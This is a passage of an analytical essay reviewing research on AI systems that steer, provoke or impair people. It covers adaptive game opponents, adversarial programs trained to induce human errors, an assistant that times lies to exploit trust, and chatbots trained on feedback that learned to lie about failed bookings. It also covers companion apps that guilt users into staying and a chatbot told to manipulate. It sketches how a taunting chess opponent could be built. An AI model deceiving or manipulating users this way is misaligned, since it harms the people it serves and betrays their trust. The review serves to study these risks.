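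Many of these systems are a form of dynamic difficulty adjustment, which makes a game easier or harder as someone plays. The simplest version responds only to the player's performance. Analytics India Magazine's *Video Games in the Future May Adjust Difficulty levels* gives the example of Resident Evil 4, a 2005 shooting game that graded players from 1 to 10 and changed the enemies' attacks and resistance to match, without most players knowing.

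Researchers at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea built fighting-game opponents that respond to an estimate of how the player feels (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Diversifying dynamic difficulty adjustment agent by integrating player state models*). JaeYoung Moon told Analytics India Magazine that earlier systems tended to aim for a 50:50 win rate, but that some people like hard games and others like easy ones. The team therefore targeted four states: challenge, competence, valence and flow (absorption in what one is doing).

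Moon and colleagues first had people fight various computer opponents and fill in a questionnaire about the experience. From these data, they trained an affect model to predict each reported state from events in the game. New opponents then chose their actions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones. Game-playing programs normally use this search to find actions that lead to a win, but these opponents used it to find actions that the model predicted would raise, for example, the player's feeling of competence.

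GIST (2022) reports that the opponents improved the experience of 20 volunteers. The sample is small, but the design is the closest here to a working version of step 2, because the opponent predicts how its own behaviour will change the player's state and acts on that prediction. It also needs no sensors, which matters because a system provoking players on a chess site would have a record of every move but no electrode readings.

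A programmer could probably turn such an opponent into a provoker by making it search for actions that lower predicted competence. However, the easiest way to make someone feel incompetent is to beat them, so the search might just find actions that win fights. The player would then lose because the opponent was strong, whatever they felt. To show that emotion contributed to the loss, a researcher would need to compare this opponent with one that was equally strong but ignored the player's state.

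Another limitation is that people answered the questionnaires after playing, so the model learned how they remembered a fight. Their answers could show little sign of a flash of anger during the fight, which may be what a provoker needs to detect.

Other systems adjust difficulty using signals from the player's body. *DL-DDA* (2021) mentions earlier work that used brain activity or facial expressions. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Physiological DDA*, assess challenge and engagement from a player's physiological responses and adjust the difficulty directly. They argue that scores measure how well someone is playing but not what state they are in.

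A game can also change how people feel without estimating their emotions. In *Continuous Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in a Visual Working Memory Game* (2023), a program learned to set the difficulty of a memory game using only the last score and difficulty level. Its reward depended on the player's score. In an experiment with 52 people, it produced better ratings for competence, tension and mood than two methods that followed fixed rules.

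### Games that set out to frighten or excite

According to *Emotion in games* (2015), designers often want players to feel fear, stress or frustration, and players put up with this for the sake of a powerful experience. A horror game that makes someone's hands shake may well impair their aim. This shows that players will accept some distress from a machine, though it is not provocation in the full sense if the company gains nothing from the missed shots.

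Researchers have automated part of this work. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) mention one system that generates levels according to the tension players experience and another that built Super Mario levels from predicted engagement, frustration and challenge. Their own program learns by trial and reward to design racetracks that make arousal rise or fall where a designer specifies.

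The affect model uses recordings of more than 100 people playing a rally-driving game, along with the players' own reports of how their arousal changed as they played. It splits each race into three-second windows and describes each window with 29 features, such as speed and distance to the other cars. To predict how arousal will change in a new window, it finds the most similar windows in the recordings and checks whether arousal rose or fell. A result near 1 means arousal will probably rise, and a result near 0 means it will probably fall.

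An artificial driver then tries out each new track, and the program compares the predicted arousal with the target:

reward = −(area between the predicted curve and the target curve)

For example, suppose the target is a rise in each of three consecutive windows, written as 1, 1, 1, and the model predicts 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The gaps add up to 0.7, so the reward is roughly −0.7. If adding a loop to the track reduced the total gap to 0.3, the reward would be about −0.3, and the program would learn to build more tracks like that one.

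Exciting tracks had loops and alternating turns, while calm ones were mostly straight. Barthet and colleagues also sorted the players into beginners, experts who became steadily more excited, and experts who calmed down after the start. Designing a calming track for the excitable experts was hard. It might be similarly hard to provoke a placid opponent.

These results come from a simulated driver and old recordings, so they show only that the program can make tracks that score well on its affect model. People who drove the new tracks might feel something else. That possibility matters more here than it would with a human designer, because learning programs are good at finding inputs that get a high score for the wrong reasons.

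The target is also only arousal, so a driver who loves loops and one who fears them could produce the same curve. To provoke someone reliably, a program would at least need to predict valence as well, and dominance to tell fear from anger. It would also need to predict how the emotion affects the person's driving, because a more aroused driver could be faster.

The model has no category for moments when nothing changed, because Barthet and colleagues removed them from the data to concentrate on the most informative moments. That makes sense for designing a track, but a provoker using the same model would have to treat values near 0.5 as "no change", or it would keep detecting small emotional changes that had not happened.

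### How far can a program trust its reading?

An accuracy score for emotion recognition measures how often a program agrees with labels that people supplied. In some collections of faces and voices, actors perform an emotion on request. In others, observers judge what a stranger seems to feel, or people report their own feelings. A program that does very well with actors can still fail with a player who is trying not to look upset. Barthet and colleagues describe collecting such labels reliably as a significant challenge in its own right.

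The more basic objection is that expressions do not reliably show what people feel. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued this in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. In the evidence they collected, adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are not angry, as chess players do when they are thinking.

Suppose a player, Nora, is angry during 10 moves out of 100 and scowls on 3 of them. She also scowls on 18 of the other 90 because she is concentrating. A camera that detects every scowl would record 21, of which 3 came from anger. Seeing her scowl therefore raises the probability that she is angry from 10% to about 14%. Better face-reading software would not improve this estimate, because the camera already detects her scowls correctly.

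Other signals have similar problems. A racing heart indicates arousal, which could come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. A raised voice may mean anger or a noisy room. Barthet and colleagues note that language models can recognise emotion in text. But a player who types "nice move" after losing her queen may be sincere or angry, and many players type nothing. Laws also restrict some uses, such as emotion recognition in European Union workplaces and schools.

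A program could do better by learning what is normal for one person. If Nora usually spends twenty seconds on a move and suddenly plays three in under ten seconds, something has probably changed, whereas that speed would be normal for someone who always plays fast. But Nora might have seen a forced sequence and known all three moves in advance, so the program would also have to check whether the moves were good, which measures her play more than her emotions.

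A system that could read a player's emotions perfectly would still have to predict the effect of a taunt, which is harder. The same remark may make one player resign and another, equally angry, concentrate harder. An affect model trained only on people's responses to ordinary play has no information about how they respond to taunts. It would need data on players who were taunted and on similar players in similar positions who were not.

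### What errors would cost a provoker

The share of a program's taunts that are mistimed depends on how rare the right moments are, as well as on how accurately the program recognises them. Suppose a taunt would impair Nora's play on 10 moves out of 100. The program recognises 80% of these moves and mistakes 20% of the others for good moments. It will taunt her 8 times at a good moment and 18 times at a bad one, so about 69% of its taunts will be mistimed. A program that taunted at random would mistime 90%.

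Whether this is good enough depends on what a mistimed taunt does. If it has no effect, the program might as well taunt Nora constantly. But if mistimed taunts hurt the program as much as they hurt provokers in Gneezy and Imas's contests, who had to be right about 84% of the time, it would have to taunt her at fewer than 2% of the bad moments, instead of 20%.

Mistimed taunts also make later ones less effective, since 18 pointless remarks would give Nora plenty of practice at ignoring the program before the 8 that might have worked. She could also switch off the chat. A cautious provoker would therefore speak only when its model gave a high probability that the moment was right, but it would then miss many good moments and affect the result less.

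The program would misread some players every time. It would taunt a player far too often if she scowls while concentrating, and never taunt one who goes quiet when upset. Playing more games against the same person would not fix this if the program kept relying on the same sign. But it could record which remarks came before mistakes and compare those games with ones in which it stayed silent. It could then learn when to speak to Nora even if it was wrong about her feelings or had no estimate of them.

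## How a program can learn to cause human errors

A program that compares games in which it taunted a player with games in which it stayed silent is learning by trial and reward, but it gets very little practice. If it needed 100,000 games to learn when a remark helps, Nora would have to play ten-minute games for almost two years without a break. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided this problem by letting a program practise on simulated people. The program received a reward whenever the simulated people did what its designers wanted, and it learned how to cause errors without being given any tactics.

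### Practising on an imitation of people

The method has three steps. First, the researchers record people playing a simple game normally and fit a neural network to their choices. This learner model takes in a player's last choice, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. It condenses the game so far into a few numbers, from which it calculates a probability for each possible next choice. Fitting the model means making this sum as small as possible:

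L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made on trial 1, and so on up to the last trial, T. A choice the model rated 80% likely adds 0.22 to the sum, and one it rated 20% likely adds 1.61.

Next, the researchers freeze the learner model and train a second program, the adversary, against it. On each trial, the adversary selects what the simulated player will see or receive, and it earns a point if the player then does what the designers want. Simulated games are quick, so the adversary can train for hundreds of thousands of rounds. It learns to maximise its total over the whole game, so it can give up points early to gain more later.

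Finally, the adversary faces new people. In two of the three games that Dezfouli and colleagues tried, the learner model updated its summary as each person made choices, so the adversary could adapt to that person.

The researchers also limited what each adversary could do. Otherwise it could have won trivially, for example by always rewarding one option and never the other.

| Game | What the adversary decided | Limit | People behind the learner model | New people |
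|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which square would pay out, and when | 25 payouts per square in 100 trials | 484 | 157 |
| Response inhibition | When the rare "don't press" signals appeared | 10% of 350 trials | 770 | 139 |
| Trust game | How much of an investment to return | Five options, from nothing to all of it | 232 | 209 |

### Hiding the payouts

In the first game, people repeatedly chose the left or right square and earned one cent for each smiley face. The game and the data for the learner model came from a competition to find the best ways of biasing people's choices, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. Both squares had the same number of payouts, but people chose the target 70% of the time.

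Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play against the learner model. The adversary first rewarded the target square several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, which used up the budget without the player collecting them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player there. If the player strayed, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while.

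Some simulated players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target square. The adversary learned to put a payout on the other square just after they left it.

These tactics were specific to people. When the researchers instead trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, it got that algorithm to make the target choice 73% of the time, but got the learner model of people to do so only 58% of the time.

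Choosing the target is not a mistake in itself, so this result shows steering rather than impairment. A later study of the same game, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), gives a better idea of how steering affects players' payouts. It used a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity. The target paid out on every second click, then every third, and so on, and the pattern broke off if the player tried the other square. The 262 people who played against this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time. They collected about 25 of the 50 payouts, no more than they would have by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 on average, and the rest 24.6.

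A hand-written rule based on a psychological hunch therefore worked about as well as a trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their rule beat every other entry in the competition, but the organisers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that mathematical models of choice were the most successful. The organisers may have been comparing only schedules fixed in advance, whereas the hand-written rule responded to each player. The main advantage of training is that nobody has to think of an effective rule first.

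### More errors and a betrayed investor

The response-inhibition game comes closer to measuring impairment because it has right and wrong answers. People press the space bar when they see a common signal, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change only the order of the signals. When it chose the order, people made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < .001). That is 23% more errors, but only about one extra error in every 160 trials.

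This adversary had no information about the person playing. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people in the original data made more mistakes on them. It still spread them out, presumably because a player who saw them all in one burst would have stayed alert. The 9.5 figure seems to come from the people the researchers tested earlier to build the learner model. If so, the researchers did not assign people at random to the two conditions, and a difference between the groups could explain some of the gap.

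In the trust game, the person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decides how much to invest with the adversary. The investment triples, and the adversary chooses how much of it to send back. The person breaks even if the adversary returns a third. An adversary rewarded for its own profit started with generous returns, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned as much as 75% to encourage them. This adversary earned significantly more than a program that made random returns.

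Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same method to promote fairness. They changed only the reward, training another adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap in earnings.

### When the imitation is wrong

A learner model predicts well only in situations like those in its data, but an adversary searches for whatever scores best, including situations no player has faced. Suppose nobody in the recorded games went 20 trials without a payout. The model will still produce a probability for the 21st trial, and it may predict that the player stays patient. The adversary might then learn to withhold payouts for long periods, but real players would switch squares or close the browser. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mistaken prediction extrapolation error.

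Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using small networks of no more than ten cells. They also suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the results to the data and refitting the model, as often as needed. In the game with two squares, the adversary got the learner model to choose the target square 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. Extrapolation error might explain part of this gap, though the researchers suggest that the people who supplied the data may have differed from those in the test.

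Newer learner models might predict people better. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) combines neural networks with cognitive models and questions the common assumption that a few running totals can sum up everything a person has learned from past rewards.

### An assistant that used up its trust

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) made the adversary an AI assistant on the same team as its victims. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the assistant's help. The students answered each question individually before seeing the assistant's answer. After a discussion, each student divided points among the three students and the assistant, based on how much they trusted each one's answer. The team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly.

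For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and gave the right answer 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, it could choose to give a wrong answer in order to lower the team's score. The difficulty was that each wrong answer also made the students trust it less. One version of the assistant predicted their trust with a formula from earlier research. Before the adjustment for sharing points among several teammates, the average trust is:

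trust = (1 + aS) / (2 + aS + bF)

S is the number of right answers the assistant has given, F is the number of wrong ones, and a and b are how strongly people react to each right and wrong answer. Suppose a is 1 and b is 3, so a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust is 9/16, or 0.56. One lie reduces it to 0.47, and the assistant then needs four right answers to restore it.

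The assistant therefore had to plan when to lie. By design, it told the truth whenever all three students were right. When it lied and the student who had been most accurate so far was also wrong on that question, it sided with that student, so its false answer had the support of the student the others had most reason to believe.

The 12 teams that faced the assistant with the formula scored lower than before, but the drop could be due to chance (p = .12). The other 13 faced an assistant that used a neural network to predict trust from the last five rounds and planned five rounds ahead. Their scores fell significantly (p < .01), and significantly more than the first group's. These students gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers as the attack went on, but too late to prevent the loss. They did not learn to rely more on their best teammate.

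No team had an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so tiredness could have contributed to the lower scores, although it wouldn't explain why one attack did more damage than the other. An assistant that is often wrong is also less useful no matter when it makes its mistakes, so the researchers would need to compare it with one that gave the same number of wrong answers at random times to find out how much the timing mattered. Because the students committed to their own answers first, the assistant could only make them worse at judging whom to believe, not at trivia itself.

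Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated the timing of attacks and found that attacking more often was not always more effective. People stop relying on an assistant after a few obvious errors, and it can then no longer influence them. The simulation included no real people, so it supports this reasoning but doesn't show how quickly people would lose trust.

### What an emotional version would need

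Nobody has shown that any of these adversaries worked through emotion. Neither Dezfouli's team nor Musaffar's measured how people felt. Some players may well have been annoyed, but hidden payouts, lapses of attention and misplaced trust can explain the results without annoyance. Musaffar and colleagues also gave language models the records of the trivia games and asked them to divide the points. The models' scores fell under attack too, which suggests that well-timed false answers can lower scores without upsetting anyone.

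To provoke people, an adversary would first need a set of actions to choose from. On Nora's chess site, these could be sending a taunt, a reminder of the rating points at stake or a neutral remark, or staying silent, with a limit of perhaps five messages per game. The learner model would need data from people who had received these messages at random moments, not only after blunders. Dezfouli and colleagues used data from several hundred people to model games with two to five options, so modelling chess with messages would probably require many more people.

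A chess program would have to be rewarded for its opponent's errors, adjusted for the difficulty of the position, because a reward for winning could teach it to play better chess instead.

The learner model's summary could come to include Nora's reaction to a taunt without anyone labelling it as anger, so the adversary would not need an affect model. This would make it easier to build but harder to understand, because nothing in the program would refer to emotion. An auditor would have to study which messages it sent and when. To rule out mere distraction, researchers would still need the comparison with neutral messages and a measure of how players felt.

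### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbot companies already have records of millions of conversations and a signal to train on, but that signal is usually users' approval or continued use rather than their mistakes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the effects of training on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users. The model soon learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, and to encourage drug use or theft if the user wanted encouragement.

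In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users who gave up never found out that the booking had failed, so they had less reason to complain. This is the closest these experiments came to provocation, since training favoured planting a doubt to prevent a bad rating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise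 finds that training against manipulation has had mixed success and can reward subtler deception.

Later research has tested whether the pattern extends beyond ratings and beyond simulated users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Most kinds of harmful content became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, so competition for an audience does not always increase disinformation. Some of the increases were also tiny in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches out of 1,024 to about 15.

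The election messages are the most relevant to emotion. Training increased the share of messages with populist rhetoric, such as talk of an assault on the constitution, from 26.7% to 30.0% for one model and from 23.0% to about 25% for the other. Nobody had asked for inflammatory language, but the simulated voters preferred messages that contained it. El and Zou compared the simulated audience with real people only for sales pitches. The real people also preferred the trained model's pitch, choosing it over the original model's 56% of the time.

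In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand showing a serious risk of distorted beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than usual. This fills a gap left by Williams and colleagues by showing that real people sometimes reward this kind of behaviour, though it doesn't show that training on their ratings caused the behaviour.

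Meta has trained chatbots on real users to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Training mainly rewarded replies that trained annotators were predicted to find more engaging. The team also selected training examples by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

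Extrapolation error occurred in one version of a commercial product. The reward model predicted that users would prefer this version's replies more than 70% of the time, but real engagement fell. This version had started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues then decided to keep the predicted preference below 65%, where they considered the reward model more reliable.

Training for engagement seems to have made this chatbot more pleasant. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, though the team changed other things over the same period. Rewarding a program for approval generally discourages provocation, because people rarely give a thumbs-up to something that has upset them. Rewarding it for continued conversation is a less reliable safeguard, since an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

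A capable model may not need training to cause human errors. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed decisions with an AI agent. When the agent was instructed to pursue a hidden manipulative goal, 62.3% of people shifted towards a harmful financial option, compared with 35.8% for a neutral agent. Adding a set of established psychological strategies did not increase the percentage (59.6%). Humans set the manipulative goal, but the agent could find effective tactics by itself.

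These studies of language models measured what people preferred, chose or kept using, but not whether they became worse at a task. A company that earns money when its users fail, such as one that sells hints in a puzzle app, would have more reason to train a program to impair them. If the app's designers rewarded the program for hint sales, and flustered players bought more hints, the program could learn to fluster players.

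## Fear, guilt and urgency in chatbot conversations

A company can instruct a chatbot to frighten people or make them feel guilty, without training it to do so. Akbulut and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, to test how much difference such an instruction makes, in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India.

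Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the opinion was about a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects.

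About a third of the participants then talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and was told to manipulate them. Another third talked to a model that had the goal but was not told to manipulate, and was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments and had no contact with an AI. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

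### Eight manipulative cues

Manipulative cues are recognisable tactics in a message that bypass reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency or scarcity, false promises, pressure to conform, blaming or disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on sources such as the news media, and casting doubt on the person's own memory or judgement.

Of the cues, only fear and guilt are named after emotions, although false urgency should also put people under pressure. The study defines an appeal to fear as a message that exaggerates a real danger or makes one up, and it did not measure whether anyone felt afraid. Counting cues therefore provides evidence about step 3 of the chain, provocation, but not about step 4, the change in emotional state.

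Another language model marked the cues in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group and appeals to guilt were the most common. If cues were spread randomly across replies, a person who received five replies would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one cue from the model instructed to manipulate and a 37% chance from the model with only a covert goal. In practice, cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

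Some of that 8.8% may come from the model imitating how people argue online. Akbulut and colleagues' conversations between the model and simulated people help to test this. When the model's only task was to help the simulated person reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal. The goal therefore made the tactics much more common, although the model may still have been imitating human advocates rather than planning to upset anyone. The model also used more cues with simulated people than with real people, so the exact percentages may not apply to real conversations.

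The model that marked the cues agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, and the raters judged about 30% of the replies it flagged to be false alarms. If the same share of flags in the policy conversations were false alarms, the 8.8% would fall to about 6%, before adding any cues the model had missed. The human raters are an unreliable standard too, since experts agreed with the model slightly more than with the raters, and didn't agree much with either.

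### Why more cues did not mean more influence

The study's counts show how many people changed sides, out of those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards:

| Subject | Cards | Model with only a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy studies, the share of replies with cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but only three more people in a hundred changed sides, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .40). The instruction made just as little difference to petitions, which 40% of people signed after talking to the manipulative model, 39% after talking to the other model, and 34% after reading the cards.

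The instruction did make the model more persuasive in some other cases. In finance, it increased the share of people who moved further towards a fund they already preferred from 42% to 49%. In health, it raised both measures of changed opinion. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the number in the finance and health conversations is unknown. The instruction may also have changed more than the tactics. People in the health studies rated the manipulative model's knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 on average and the other model's at 2.8, so the other model may simply have been less convincing on health.

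A likely explanation for the policy result is that both models gave people arguments, and people were persuaded mainly by those. Cues may also make a model more persuasive in some conversations and less persuasive in others. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations and found that people were less likely to change their beliefs if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them if it had disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards, such as donating.

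These associations do not show that fear backfires, because the model determined when to use it. If the model used fear mainly when a person remained unconvinced after three replies, fear would appear most often in conversations that were already going badly, even if it helped a little each time. To test whether fear backfires, an experimenter would have to randomly assign which conversations included an appeal to fear.

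In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing than participants from the other countries to commit themselves or their money, even though the conversations strengthened their existing beliefs less often. The results of a manipulation test in one country may therefore not hold in another.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so their owners gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the chatbots reply when someone tries to leave.

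A goodbye is an easy cue for a program to act on, because a short list of phrases such as "gtg" is enough to recognise one. It is harder to tell from a chess player's moves whether she is upset. In three sets of chatbot conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers used GPT-4o to play a user of six popular chatbot apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the 1,000 replies to these goodbyes used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to improve wellbeing, did this, so the rate across all six apps was 31%.

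This shows that the tactics are common, but not that anyone designed them to keep people online. Some of the apps let people create characters, so a clingy reply may be part of a role that another user wrote. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, training or something else. Training for engagement could produce it, since a reply that delays a goodbye leads to more messages.

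In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the apps, chosen at random. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 others read a similar exchange, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to quit it.

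| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the person is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the person | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

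All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint. It is so large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost none. People who got the hint stayed about 80 seconds longer.

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, and curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain the increase, even though some replies seemed designed to cause guilt. Anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which suggests that angry people sent quick retorts, such as "Are you threatening me?"

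This is fairly good evidence for step 4, because the researchers randomised the replies and asked about emotions. It is weaker evidence that anger caused the extra messages, because people rated their anger only after they had finished. A long, irritating exchange could have made them remember the first reply as more annoying than it was.

It is also doubtful whether staying longer counts as impairment. In 250 conversations where people wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, so in a sense they were failing at something they were trying to do. But leaving took only two clicks, and they had said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so some may have been happy to stay. Others were being polite, as 43% of those who wrote back were, or wanted the last word, and people can stay for any of these reasons without having become less capable.

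Upsetting people also served the app poorly. The reply about existing only for the person kept people in the conversation 26 seconds longer than the neutral one, but raised their intention to quit by 24 points. The hint added three times as much time without making people any more inclined to quit. Everyone who wrote back to it showed curiosity, and only 4% reacted negatively. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A company that tracked both time and cancellations would have good reason to provoke curiosity rather than distress.

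### Anger as a bargaining tactic

Expressing anger can also help a program in a negotiation, even if it doesn't make the other person angry. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents on Negotiations with Humans* (2011), Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch had people negotiate with a computer agent that expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, through text or an animated face. People knew they were dealing with a computer, but they still conceded more to an agent that expressed anger than to one that expressed happiness, as earlier studies had found with human opponents.

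A common explanation is that buyers treat a seller's anger as information about the lowest price she would take. If she gets angry at an offer of £60, she probably won't accept it, so a buyer who raises his offer may be reasoning well. A program that fakes anger would then mislead him without impairing his reasoning. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking the buyer to guess the seller's lowest price. If his guess fully explains his offer, there is no need to attribute it to distress as well.

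Fake anger can also backfire. Stéphane Côté and colleagues found in 2013 that people made higher demands of a human negotiator who faked anger, apparently because they trusted the negotiator less. People who assume that a machine has no feelings might react the same way to its displays of anger.

Later tests have often had language models negotiate with each other instead of with people. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that a model could improve its payoff by 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warm agents generally did better, though dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. A language model's concession to a desperate opponent is weak evidence about how an upset person would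 bargain.

### Does arousal make people easier to defraud?

Fraudsters often try to excite or alarm people before asking for money. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (2018), Katharina Kircanski and colleagues tested whether this makes people easier to defraud. They tried to put people aged 30 to 40 and 65 to 85 into a pleasant high-arousal state, an unpleasant high-arousal state or a calmer one, then showed them misleading advertisements. Among people who reacted as intended, both kinds of high arousal increased the intention to buy, by similar amounts in the two age groups.

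Limiting the result to people "who reacted as intended" weakens it. People who are easily excited in a laboratory may also be more inclined to buy things, so the comparison is no longer fully random. A stronger intention to buy also does not necessarily mean worse judgement, because an aroused person may want more of everything, including honestly advertised goods.

If arousal does make people easier to defraud, fear has no special advantage, because pleasant excitement worked too. Instead of warning an investor about a loss, a chatbot could tell him that he is about to miss a large gain. Like the hint in the companion experiment, this might bring in money without making him angry enough to leave. But Kircanski's experiment tested only whether aroused people are easier to sell to, since neither a machine nor a seller caused the arousal.

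### How far facts go on their own

Research on AI persuasion suggests that chatbots can often change people's minds without upsetting them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories. A version that wasn't instructed to persuade, but could still give relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced people's belief by an average of 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Only a version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was clearly less effective. In election experiments, chatbots also became far less persuasive when instructed not to use facts, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

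*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The models changed opinions on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI and limited a version of the AI to a debater's writing speed and length. The limited AI and the debaters who had practised were equally persuasive.

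Slowing the AI down reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims, including false ones, predicted how persuasive the different groups of humans and AIs were more accurately than the number of true claims did. Human persuaders did no better by telling stories or appealing to people's values than by giving information.

This suggests that a chatbot might also impair reasoning without causing distress. An ordinary AI reply in these experiments had 294 words and arrived in under a second. On the distraction account, reading that much could take up the working memory a person needs to find the weak point in an argument. People were bad at noticing false claims, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the speaker had made things up. But people may be just as bad at this in a slow conversation,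 so the correlation doesn't show that speed was the cause.

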